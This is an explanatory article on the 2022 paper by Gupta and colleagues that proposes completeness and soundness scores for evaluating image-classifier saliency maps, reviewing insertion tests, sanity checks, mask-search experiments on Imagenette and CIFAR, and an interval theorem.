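# Completeness and soundness as tests of saliency maps: the 2022 paper by Gupta, Saunshi, Yu, Lyu and Arora

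## What is a saliency map, and what was wrong with the usual way of testing one?

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an input that mattered most to a neural network's answer. For a photograph, it gives each pixel a score, and people take the bright areas as the reason for the label. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (NeurIPS 2022, oral), Arushi Gupta, Nikunj Saunshi, Dingli Yu, Kaifeng Lyu and Sanjeev Arora argued that the usual tests of these maps check only whether a map can justify the network's answer. The tests don't check whether the same method could justify a wrong answer about as well, which it sometimes can.

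### From pixels to a heat map

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, has ten labels, including "ship", "bird", "cat" and "frog". ImageNet, a much larger collection, has 1,000. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

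A saliency method takes the network, the input and a label, and returns a heat map for that label. The choice of label affects the map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. The heat map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. In a picture of two birds, the same network gave "person" a probability of 39%, and most of the heat for "person" was on the left bird.

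One family of methods uses gradients to assign credit to pixels. An early example, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), used the derivative of a label's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) points out that if the classifier is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every picture, so it can't be specific to any one of them. Gradient × Input avoids this by multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, which makes the maps crisper. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a coarser grid of features.

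The other family searches for a mask, a heat map with values from 0 to 1 that says how much of each pixel to keep. Fong and Vedaldi set this up as a game. In the "preservation" version, the computer looks for the smallest part of the picture that keeps the label's score high, by minimizing

λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x; m)),

where m is the mask, Φ(x; m) is the picture after masking and f_c is the network's score for label c. The first term charges for every pixel kept and the second rewards a high score. In the "deletion" version, the computer looks for the smallest part whose removal makes the score collapse. Removing a pixel can mean replacing it with a constant color, with noise or with a blur. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs no gradients at all: it tries many random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks under which the network still finds the label probable.

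A search for a mask can find one that lowers the score by triggering quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion examples, the mask had structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky and left the pole it should have removed. Fong and Vedaldi responded by shifting the mask at random during the search and by upsampling, which means learning a coarse mask (28 by 28 in their case) and enlarging it. They also added a total-variation (TV) penalty, which grows with the differences between adjacent mask values and so favours smooth, connected regions.

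### The insertion and deletion tests

Researchers have had to invent tests for heat maps because there are no known correct ones to compare them against. An extrinsic evaluation relies on something outside the network, most often human annotations. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its hottest pixel lies inside the box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that this measures agreement with people. If a network recognizes cars partly by the road under them, a heat map that correctly highlights the road is marked down. They wanted an intrinsic evaluation, which uses only the network, its data and the heat map, with no human judgement and no newly trained network.

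Their insertion test runs as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their heat-map scores for the label.
2. Start from a canvas without the picture, either a constant color or a heavy blur of the original.
3. Put the real pixels back, highest-ranked first, and record the network's probability for the label along the way.
4. Plot that probability against the share of pixels restored, and take the area under the curve.

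A large area under the insertion curve means that the top-ranked pixels quickly brought the label back. The deletion test starts from the full picture and replaces the top-ranked pixels with a constant value, so a small area is good in that test. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes a case from the RISE paper where hiding about 4% of the pixels was enough to overturn the classification. Gupta and colleagues built on the insertion test with a gray canvas. The area under that curve, called the "insertion score" here, is the network's average probability for the label as more top-ranked pixels appear on gray.

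Researchers worried about the choice of canvas from the start. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that if the region restored on a constant canvas is oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore inserted pixels onto a blurred copy of the picture, which has fewer sharp edges. This also gave every method a higher score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a related reason. Deletion starts from a real image and stays close to it for a while, whereas insertion starts from a black image far from anything in the data.

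### Why a high insertion score proves less than it seems to

A network may still answer "bird" when given a masked input, which is a picture with its top-ranked pixels kept and the rest turned gray. Gupta and colleagues dispute that this shows the kept pixels caused the network's original answer.

A masked input contains both the contents of the kept pixels and a pattern, the layout of gray and non-gray, which the saliency method chose using the label. The balloon is the simplest case, where the outline alone suggests an object. Similarly, someone with a black marker can cross out words in a newspaper article until the rest reads as a threat. That person created the threat, even though every remaining word comes from the article. A method that searches for masks has a lot of this freedom, because a 32-by-32 picture has 1,024 pixels and so 2^1024 possible sets of pixels to keep.

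A good way to test whether the pattern itself contributes to the score is to make a map for a label to which the network gives almost no probability. Gupta and colleagues did this with two CIFAR-10 photographs, one of a ship and one of a bird. On the unaltered pictures, the network gave "cat" (for the ship) and "frog" (for the bird) a probability of at most 0.00001. Masks for those labels still reached insertion scores of about 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog", compared with 0.94 for "ship" and 0.90 for "bird". All the masks were made with a TV penalty, so smoothing had not removed the problem.

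The frog result is more damaging because the same procedure that gives an insertion score of 0.90 for "bird" gives 0.71 for "frog", a label to which the network assigned almost no probability. The 0.90 is therefore weaker support for the bird heat map than it appears. The two pictures don't show how common this problem is, and the gray pattern may not account for all of the 0.71. Some pixels in the bird photograph may well count toward "frog" but normally be outweighed by the rest of the picture. Even then, the usual reading of the test would be hard to defend, because the masked input gets a high probability for a label that the full picture does not support, whether the signal comes from the gray pattern or from selecting only the evidence for "frog".

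Gupta and colleagues therefore wanted two requirements instead of the one the field had been using. Completeness means that if the network assigns a label a high probability, the label gets a heat map with a correspondingly high insertion score. Soundness means that if the network assigns a label a low probability, the label does not get a heat map with a high insertion score. They took both words from logic, where a complete system can prove every true statement and a sound system cannot prove any false ones.

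### An earlier scare, and the idea of comparing labels

Two of the 2022 paper's authors had been making maps for wrong labels since 2019, for a different reason. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that an edge detector produces pictures strikingly like those of some saliency methods. An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. So a map could look convincing and have nothing to do with the network it was supposed to explain.

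They proposed two checks. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compared the resulting maps with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorized its training set and does no better than chance on new images. In both checks, a method that explains what a network has learned should produce a very different map than it does for the properly trained network.

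Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed when the upper layers' weights were randomized. Gradient × Input gave mixed results. The signs of its pixel scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but in the paper's example, a photograph of a junco, the bird was still visible after several rounds of randomization. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the multiplication by the input. A picture multiplied pixel by pixel by random numbers still looks like the picture, especially when its background is zero.

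Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to fix Gradient × Input. Earlier methods drew a map only for the chosen label, but Gupta and Arora drew maps for the other labels too. For a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a collection of digit images, the 3 was clearly visible in every map they showed, and the map for "7" gave positive scores to pixels where one would expect a 7 to have ink. Much of what the maps highlighted evidently reflected the picture and had little to do with the decision.

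They needed a common scale to compare scores between labels, and found it in an older property, also called completeness, which requires a label's pixel scores to add up to its logit. ("Sum-to-output completeness" is a safer name, because the 2022 paper uses "completeness" for something else.) In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, the Gradient × Input scores add up exactly to the logit if the units have no added constants. Without these constants, the network satisfies f(λx) = λf(x). Differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives x·∇f(x) = f(x), and the left side is the sum of the pixel scores. With added constants, the sum no longer matches the logit, though in a test on one ImageNet picture it still rose roughly in line with it.

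Under their rule, labels compete for each pixel. A label "wins" a pixel if its score there is positive and higher than every other label's, or negative and lower than every other label's. The label's map keeps the scores of the pixels it wins and sets all the others to zero. If a pixel scores 0.3 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and −0.1 for "ship", the "cat" map shows zero there, even though the "cat" score is positive, because the "dog" score is higher.

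This leaves very few pixels on a randomized network. No label has an advantage there, so with k labels each has a 1/k chance of the highest score at any pixel, and Gupta and Arora concluded that a pixel goes blank with probability 1 − 1/k. That seems slightly too high, since a pixel is also kept when the label's score is negative and the lowest of all, which would bring the surviving share closer to 2/k. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the share would be about 0.2% instead of 0.1%, which makes no practical difference.

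A trained network's map holds up better, though Gupta and Arora could only partly derive why. They found that the chosen label's logit is often two to four times as large as the others. Since the pixel scores roughly add up to the logit, that label has a larger total score with which to compete. Labels also tend to have their scores concentrated on few pixels. If each label relies on a fifth of the picture, we would expect two labels to compete over only about 4% of it.

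In Gupta and Arora's experiments on an ImageNet picture of a bird, the competitive map went almost blank when any single layer was random, while ordinary Gradient × Input still showed the bird. After training on shuffled MNIST labels, the digit 3 remained visible in the ordinary map but disappeared from the competitive one. This evidence is a handful of pictures judged by eye, and the blankness largely follows from the competitive rule itself. It shows that the method depends on the network's weights, but not that its maps for a trained network are correct. Gupta and Arora thought the checks were rather blunt, because they wreck the network, and asked for subtler ones.

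Yona and Greenfeld (2021) then argued, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that the choice of task confounds the checks. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so even a random network may respond to the digit. A map that highlights the digit is then correct for both the random and the trained network, and we can't judge the saliency method by how similar the two maps are.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps from trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, the network had to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. In another, each picture paired two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks guided backpropagation, which had failed the original checks, gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, just as plain gradients did. Yona and Greenfeld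 accepted that a map which ignores the network is useless for explaining it, but they worried that a carefully run check might be too weak to separate one method from another. They tested only two methods, so their results suggest this weakness without establishing it in general. Researchers have kept using the checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies weight randomization to support its own maps.

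The 2022 proposal makes the comparison between labels part of the test instead of part of the saliency method. The test changes only the label, keeping the network's weights and the picture the same. This is much less disruptive than randomizing a layer, and a method can fail the test even when its maps depend heavily on the network, as the masks for "frog" did.

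## How are completeness and soundness defined and calculated?

Gupta and colleagues treat a heat map m as a proof of the statement "the network thinks x has label a", where x is the picture. Networks spread their probability over several labels, so such a statement is rarely just true or false. Its degree of truth is f(x, a), the probability that the network gives to label a on the unaltered picture. The insertion score, g(x, a, m), is the proof's grade. Completeness means that proofs of mostly true statements get high grades, and soundness means that proofs of mostly false statements get low ones.

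The analogy with logic is loose. In logic we trust the proof checker, but the insertion score, which plays that role here, is unreliable, since it gave 0.71 to the "frog" mask. Completeness and soundness still use this score, and they test the saliency method that produces the masks. A method can therefore count as sound because it never produces the misleading masks, even though they exist and would score highly.

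### From a heat map to a grade

The definitions allow almost anything as a saliency method, including one that uses gradients or the network's inner layers. Only the order of the pixel scores affects the grade.

In symbols, the insertion score that Gupta and colleagues use is

g(x, a, m) = (1/d) · [f(x₁, a) + f(x₂, a) + … + f(x_d, a)],

where d is the number of pixels and x_s is the masked input with the top s pixels kept. The general version of the definition permits other alterations, such as a blur in place of gray. Gupta and colleagues preferred the full curve because it compares all methods at the same numbers of pixels, and because nobody has to choose one arbitrary number at which to compare them.

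Averaging over the whole curve limits how high a map can score. *AttributionLab* (2023) points this out for artificial images made of ones and zeros, in which a perfect map ranks all the ones first. The curve then rises in a straight line while the ones appear and stays at 1 afterwards, so even a perfect map has an area below 1. If the ones made up a fifth of the image, the area would be 0.9. We don't know the maximum for a photograph, but a label with a probability of 0.99 will usually have an insertion score somewhat below 0.99 under any map.

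### The two inequalities

A method is α-complete for a given network, picture and label if

g(x, a, m) ≥ α · f(x, a),

and β-sound if

g(x, a, m) ≤ f(x, a) / β.

Both α and β are at most 1, and values closer to 1 are better. Together, the inequalities limit the insertion score to a range around the network's own probability. If f is 0.6 and both α and β are 0.8, the insertion score must lie between 0.48 and 0.75. If α and β are both 1, it must equal 0.6.

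To score a particular map, Gupta and colleagues turn the inequalities around and calculate the best α and β that the map achieves:

α(x, a) = min{ max(g, ε₁) / f, 1 }

β(x, a) = min{ max(f, ε₂) / g, 1 }

The ε's are small thresholds for labels with very low probabilities. Without them, completeness is g/f and soundness is f/g, each capped at 1, so at most one of the two can be below 1 for any single label. Completeness falls below 1 when g is lower than the network's probability f, and soundness does when g is higher. A method can therefore score badly on both only if g is too low for some labels or pictures and too high for others.

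Because the scores are ratios, the same overshoot lowers soundness more for an improbable label. An overshoot from 0.67 to 0.83 gives a soundness of 0.81, while one from 0.13 to 0.29 gives 0.45. That seems right for a test meant to catch support for labels to which the network gave low probability.

### Why every label needs a map

For each picture, Gupta and colleagues take the lowest completeness over all labels, and separately the lowest soundness. They then average over pictures, which gives the method M its overall scores:

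α(M) = E_x[ min_a α(x, a) ]

β(M) = E_x[ min_a β(x, a) ]

(The paper prints the second minimum as running over β, which must be a slip for a.) A method has to produce a map for every label, or at least for every label with a non-negligible probability, because a map for the predicted label alone leaves most of the terms in these minimums undefined. The worst case is taken within each picture and then averaged across pictures, so a method that fails completely on a few pictures can still have a good average.

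This differs from the ordinary insertion test, which needs only one map, for the predicted label, and rewards the highest possible score. Most of the field still works that way. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) wrote eight prominent criteria, including the insertion score, in a common formal language. For a classifier, all eight track the score of the predicted class. Seven average over the altered inputs and the eighth computes a correlation, so none takes a worst case over labels.

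The extra maps require a lot of computation. Gupta and colleagues' own method takes 2,000 optimization steps per map and tries ten altered pictures at each step, for a total of 20,000. Making a map for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels therefore takes 20 million altered pictures for one photograph. They point out that this computation is needed only when designing or evaluating a method, and that one could check soundness for just the few most probable labels.

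### A desk and a desktop computer

Gupta and colleagues work through one ImageNet photograph, for which the network gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. They compare three sets of maps. Two come from their own mask search, with TV penalties of 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. The third comes from a method by Jason Phang, Jungkyu Park and Krzysztof Geras. Both thresholds are zero in this example.

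| | TV penalty 0.01 | TV penalty 0.001 | Phang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score, "desk" (f = 0.67) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Insertion score, "desktop computer" (f = 0.13) | 0.15 | 0.29 | about 0.08 |
| Completeness, "desk" | 0.97 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Completeness, "desktop computer" | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| **Worst-case completeness** | **0.97** | **1** | **0.58** |
| Soundness, "desk" | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
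| Soundness, "desktop computer" | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |
| **Worst-case soundness** | **0.89** | **0.44** | **1** |

The 0.08 is calculated from the completeness of 0.58 (0.58 × 0.13 ≈ 0.08) and doesn't appear in the paper. The soundness is given as 0.89, but the printed inputs give 0.13/0.15 ≈ 0.87, presumably because Gupta and colleagues calculated the soundness before rounding the inputs.

The weak TV penalty ranks first on completeness, followed by the stronger penalty and then the method of Phang and colleagues. The order is reversed for soundness. On an ordinary insertion test for "desk", the weak penalty would have scored highest, at 0.70, and the test would not have shown that the same procedure more than doubles the network's probability for "desktop computer".

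Phang and colleagues' method, which returns the same map for either label, has perfect soundness because its maps undershoot for both labels, and a map that undershoots can't lose soundness. A soundness score therefore means little without the completeness score. Gupta and colleagues don't combine the two scores, so when one method is better on completeness and another on soundness, the reader has to decide which matters more. In this example, I expect most readers to choose the stronger penalty, which loses 0.03 of completeness but gains 0.45 of soundness.

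The example is also easier than the full definition because it covers only two of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The remaining 0.20 of the probability is spread over the other 998, and including them could make the worst case much lower.

### How much the thresholds matter

If a label's probability is below ε₁, its completeness is automatically 1, so the label does not affect the worst case. Soundness has no such exemption. If a label's probability is below ε₂, the calculation uses ε₂ instead, so a map for that label loses soundness only when its insertion score exceeds ε₂.

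A threshold like this is necessary. Suppose a label has a probability of 0.00001 and its map gets an insertion score of 0.001. That score is too low to convince anyone that the label is correct, but without a threshold the map's soundness would be 0.01, and this one label would set the worst-case soundness for the whole picture.

But soundness depends heavily on the choice of ε₂. For the "frog" mask, whose insertion score is 0.71, soundness is about 0.001 if ε₂ is 0.001 and about 0.14 if ε₂ is 0.1. For the "cat" mask, whose score is 0.18, it rises from about 0.006 to about 0.56. Since an insertion score can't exceed 1, ε₂ is also the lowest soundness a map can have.

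Gupta and colleagues use both values. The main text gives ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.001 for all evaluations, but the appendices depart from this:

- One CIFAR-10 experiment sets ε₂ to 0.1. It also averages the insertion curve only between 20% and 60% of the pixels.
- Further experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet set ε₁ to 0 and ε₂ to 0.1, and take the worst case over only the two most probable labels. A minimum over two labels can't be lower than a minimum over all of them, so this too can only raise the soundness scores.

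As a result, we can compare soundness figures within one of the paper's tables but not across tables with different settings. For example, in the first of these appendix experiments, average worst-case soundness without a TV penalty was 0.10, the lowest value possible with that experiment's settings. The same masks could have scored far lower with ε₂ at 0.001.

### The other meaning of "completeness"

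The older property, sum-to-output completeness, requires the pixel scores to add up to the network's output on the picture minus its output on a baseline, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who state this property in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered it a check that the scores account for the output comprehensively. They thought it most useful where the output's numerical value matters, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums. Their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies it by adding up each pixel's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the picture and multiplying the total by the change in that pixel.

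The same idea has several names. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list it as "efficiency" for Shapley values, which divide credit the way a team might divide its winnings, and as "local accuracy" for the SHAP methods built on them. It is called "summation-to-delta" for DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has the same property because it conserves the total from one layer to the next.

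Neither kind of completeness implies the other. Multiplying every score in a heat map by ten makes the sum wrong but keeps the ranking the same, so the insertion score and both of the 2022 scores don't change. A correct sum also doesn't determine how the pixels rank. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign ½ to each input. With the baseline (1, 0), they assign 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both pairs add up correctly, but they rank the inputs differently.

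### What the scores leave out

Neither score depends on whether people can understand the map. A mask of scattered specks gets full marks if its insertion score matches the network's probability. Gupta and colleagues say that the word "artifact" has no interpretation in their framework, because what looks like an artifact to a person may matter to the network. They accept that this is a weakness for anyone who wants maps that people can use.

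They also name three axioms from Sundararajan and colleagues that their scores don't capture:

- **Sensitivity (a).** If a picture and the baseline differ in one feature and the network's outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the whole change.
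- **Sensitivity (b).** A feature on which the network's function doesn't depend must get a score of zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function must get the same maps. DeepLIFT and LRP violate this, because their results depend on how the network carries out the calculation.

The 2022 scores could fail to detect a violation. If a saliency map of a 224-by-224 picture ranks a pixel that the network ignores above all the others, every other pixel is inserted at most one step late, which changes the insertion score by no more than 1/50,176. Implementation invariance is a relation between two networks, but the scores are calculated for one network at a time.

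Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they thought that experiments couldn't separate three sources of trouble: unnatural-looking altered pictures, faults in the network and a bad attribution method. The 2022 scores partly share this problem. A low soundness score shows that a method's masks raise the probability of an unlikely label, but the cause may be how the network responds to patterns of gray as much as the method itself.

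The definitions have a more awkward omission, pictures with several correct labels. They assume a single label per picture, and softmax probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a photograph contains an elephant and a zebra, and the network gives "elephant" 0.95 and "zebra" 0.04. A mask that isolates the zebra might well get an insertion score of 0.8 for "zebra", but its soundness would be only 0.05, even though it shows the right animal.

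Gupta and colleagues present separate elephant and zebra masks as a practical benefit of making a map for every label, but their soundness score may penalize such masks. They leave open how to extend soundness to pictures that contain both animals. Their definitions allow another function of the network in place of f, and a network that gives each label an independent probability might avoid the conflict, since a high probability for "elephant" would no longer force a low one for "zebra".

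## What did the experiments and the theorem show?

Gupta and colleagues wrote their own mask search and compared its scores with those of several older methods. Their main finding is that a total variation (TV) penalty and upsampling, which people had used because the masks looked better, also make it harder to find a convincing mask for a wrong label. They proved a small theorem that supports this. The two techniques lower completeness slightly in the main test but considerably in some of the others. A method can also get a high soundness score without trying to explain the less probable labels.

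### The mask search

For a picture x and a label a, the search looks for the mask M that minimizes

L(M) = E[ −log f(x̃, a) ] + λ_TV · TV(M) + λ₁ · ‖M‖₁, where x̃ = M·x + (1 − M)·x̄.

Here x̄ is a random training image, and x̃ blends it with the original image. The mask value at each pixel is the original's share of the blend, so x̃ shows the original pixel where the mask is 1, the random image's pixel where it is 0, and a mix that is 70% original where it is 0.7.

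The first term is zero if the network gives the label a probability of 100% on the blend, and about 4.6 if the probability is 1%. E is the average over random images. The second term is the TV penalty, and the third adds up the mask's values, which keeps the mask small. The two λ's set how much each penalty counts.

Most earlier searches filled the hidden pixels with gray or a blur. When a random image fills them instead, the kept pixels have to lead the classifier to predict "desk" even though the rest of the picture shows parts of something else, such as a dog. The mask's outline should also be less likely to suggest an object by itself, because it no longer stands out against a uniform background.

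The search draws ten new random images at each of its 2,000 steps. With upsampling by a factor of 4, it adjusts a 56 by 56 grid of values and interpolates it to 224 by 224, so it chooses 3,136 values instead of 50,176.

A peer reviewer objected that the replacement strategy wasn't new. Statisticians call it hot-deck imputation, which fills a gap in one record with a value from another. Earlier work on explanations had found that it gave much the same results as filling in the average. The final paper acknowledges the connection but states that the choice does matter on Imagenette, the main test set.

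### Results on Imagenette

Gupta and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 random test pictures from Imagenette, which contains only ten of ImageNet's categories, so it was practical to compute a map for every label. They used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. One rival method, from Phang, Park and Geras's *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), trains a second neural network to produce masks. The comparison also included two deliberately uninformative baselines: a map of random noise, and a "centered Gaussian", which is a smooth blob in the middle of the picture.

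| | Completeness | Soundness | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask search, default | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| No upsampling | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Weaker TV penalty (0.001) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gray filling | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
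| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Centered Gaussian | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

(The default TV penalty is 0.01. One caption in the paper gives it as 0.001, but the same caption lists 0.001 as a variation on the default, so this must be a slip.)

The default search ties for the best soundness and scores well above the older methods on completeness. Dropping the upsampling raises completeness by 0.02 but lowers soundness by 0.26, and weakening the penalty raises completeness by 0.03 but lowers soundness by 0.19. The versions with less smoothing score better on both the insertion and deletion tests, so choosing settings by those tests would have meant reducing the smoothing. The soundness results are a reason to keep it that doesn't depend on how the masks look to people.

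Although the insertion score uses a gray canvas, a search that fills the hidden pixels with gray does worse on it than one that fills them with random images. Gupta and colleagues think random images produce better masks because they make the task harder. Another possible reason is that a small set of pixels is often enough on gray. A search that stops there leaves the remaining pixels in a nearly arbitrary order, which could lower the insertion score because the score averages over the whole ranking.

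The soundness of 0.84 is surprisingly high. With ε₂ at 0.001, if a label has a probability below 0.001 and its map reaches an insertion score of 0.01, the picture's soundness is at most 0.1. An average of 0.84 means this happened on fewer than one picture in five. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the "frog" mask reached 0.71. Imagenette's categories are easy to tell apart (they include a fish, a church and a golf ball), which probably helps, and the CIFAR-10 masks also had no upsampling. I wouldn't expect soundness to be as high for labels that resemble each other.

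On the deletion test, the default search did worse than the random map. Gupta and colleagues gave two reasons. The first is that their search looks for pixels that are enough to bring out the label, but doesn't require the label to disappear when those pixels are deleted. If a picture shows two dogs, one is enough for "dog", but deleting it leaves the other. The second is that the test gives little information on these pictures, which they inferred from the random map's good score. The second reason is less convincing, because Phang and colleagues' masks and Gradient × Input both beat the random map. It is stronger for CIFAR-10, where every method they tried did worse than random.

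The centered Gaussian is a bigger problem for the insertion test. It depends on neither the picture nor the network, yet it ties with the default search at 0.74, presumably because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. To check this explanation, Gupta and colleagues cut a random corner out of each picture, enlarged that corner and repeated the test.

The blob's insertion score fell to 0.62, but the default search's score fell almost as much, to 0.64, and the random map's fell from 0.45 to 0.35. Most of the blob's drop therefore seems to come from the corner pictures being harder. Completeness and soundness distinguish the blob from the search much better. The blob fell from 0.64 to 0.50 on completeness and from 0.71 to 0.54 on soundness, while the search fell from 0.84 to 0.76 on completeness and stayed at 0.84 on soundness. These results are probably the paper's best evidence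 that the new scores detect something the insertion test does not.

### What smoothing costs

Gupta and colleagues describe the TV penalty as hurting completeness only slightly. That fits the Imagenette figures, but those compare a weak penalty with a stronger one. Their appendix also has comparisons with no penalty at all:

| | Completeness: no penalty | Completeness: penalty 0.01 | Soundness: no penalty | Soundness: penalty 0.01 |
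|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

These scores count only the two most probable labels and use the more lenient ε₂ of 0.1. On ImageNet, the penalty lowers completeness by 0.21 and raises soundness by 0.51. Losing a fifth of the completeness isn't slight, though most people would probably accept it for the gain in soundness.

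On ImageNet, upsampling without the penalty gave 0.87 for completeness and 0.38 for soundness. Using both gave 0.71 and 0.75, so adding upsampling to the penalty raised soundness by only 0.05 and lowered completeness by 0.05. On Imagenette, upsampling raised soundness by 0.26 and lowered completeness by 0.02. The two experiments used different thresholds, networks and labels, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

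The penalty helps much less when every label counts. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with all ten labels, a penalty of 0.1, ten times the usual strength, lowered completeness from 0.99 to 0.80 and raised soundness from 0.10 to 0.19. That is still close to 0.10, the lowest possible value in this experiment, so a typical picture still had at least one wrong label with a persuasive mask, whose insertion score was very roughly 0.5.

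Some trade-off is to be expected. Smoothing rules out many masks, so the best remaining mask for any label, right or wrong, tends to score lower. Smoothing improves soundness because wrong labels usually depend more than right labels do on the masks it rules out.

### One map for every label

Phang and colleagues' method matched the default search on soundness, but it doesn't search for masks for wrong labels. Its mask-making network takes the classifier's inner activations as input but not a label, so it produces a label-independent map, a heat map that is the same for every label. Phang and colleagues left the label out on purpose, because people often want an explanation for a picture whose correct label they don't know.

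Such a map satisfies soundness almost automatically, as it did for "desktop computer" in the desk photograph, although the method never made a map for that label.

Gupta and colleagues called this "cheating", though they acknowledged that it can be unintentional. To see how much it helps, they made their own method do the same, using the correct label's mask for all labels. Soundness rose sharply and completeness didn't drop. Completeness probably held up because the ε₁ threshold exempts every label with a probability below 0.01, which on many pictures leaves only the predicted label.

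To address this, Gupta and colleagues add a score that measures the worst completeness among the labels the network did not predict, on pictures where the second most probable label has a probability of at least 0.01. To score well, a method must produce reasonably good maps for those labels too. Phang and colleagues' masks and the "cheating" version of the search both scored badly.

This catches a method that uses one map for every label, but it could still miss a method that makes proper maps for labels with probability above 0.01 and reuses the top label's map for the rest. That method would do well on the additional score and still get its soundness on the improbable labels without making proper maps for them. Soundness matters most for those labels.

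The comparison is also a little unfair to Phang and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues used one of the Phang group's "classifier-agnostic" models, which was trained against a changing pool of classifiers to find every region that some classifier might use. Phang and colleagues had warned that this approach "may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier".

For photographs with both an elephant and a zebra, Phang and colleagues' model gave the same mask for both labels, covering both animals, while the mask search gave each animal its own mask. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in ImageNet pictures with two correct labels, though they showed only a few examples and judged them by eye.

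The reviewer who raised hot-deck imputation also complained that the paper didn't discuss its limitations. The final version discusses them and warns that someone might use good scores as "proof" that a saliency method is safe for high-risk applications. Gupta and colleagues recommend treating the scores as a sanity check and also applying other tests, including the axioms and weight randomization. The loophole makes this good advice, since a method can reach a soundness of 0.84 without taking the wrong labels into account.

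### The theorem about intervals

The theorem is about a much simpler classifier than the image classifier. Its input is a list of d numbers, called coordinates. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. The label is +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. A map keeps some of the coordinates and sets the others to zero. It "certifies" a label if the weighted sum of the coordinates it keeps has that label's sign.

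Suppose there are eight contributions:

0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2

The coordinates add up to 0.7, so the label is +1. The soundness problem is that someone who can choose coordinates freely could keep only the three negative ones, which add up to −0.4, and so certify the wrong label, −1.

Now suppose the map has to be an interval, an unbroken run of coordinates. One interval of length 3 still certifies −1, because the second, third and fourth contributions add up to −0.1. No interval of length 4 does, because their totals range from 0.1 to 0.5. Requiring an interval is a strict form of TV constraint. The mask switches on at most once and off at most once along the list, so its total variation is at most 2.

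Gupta and colleagues assume that the input and the weights, as vectors, both have length 1, and that no coordinate of either is larger than 10/√d, so that a few coordinates can't dominate. The total must favour the correct label by a margin of at least γ. Finally, the coordinates must be in random order. Then, for any small probability of failure δ and up to constant factors:

- **Completeness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, some interval of length (1/γ²)·log(1/δ) certifies the correct label.
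- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, no interval of length (1/γ²)·log(d/δ) certifies the wrong label.

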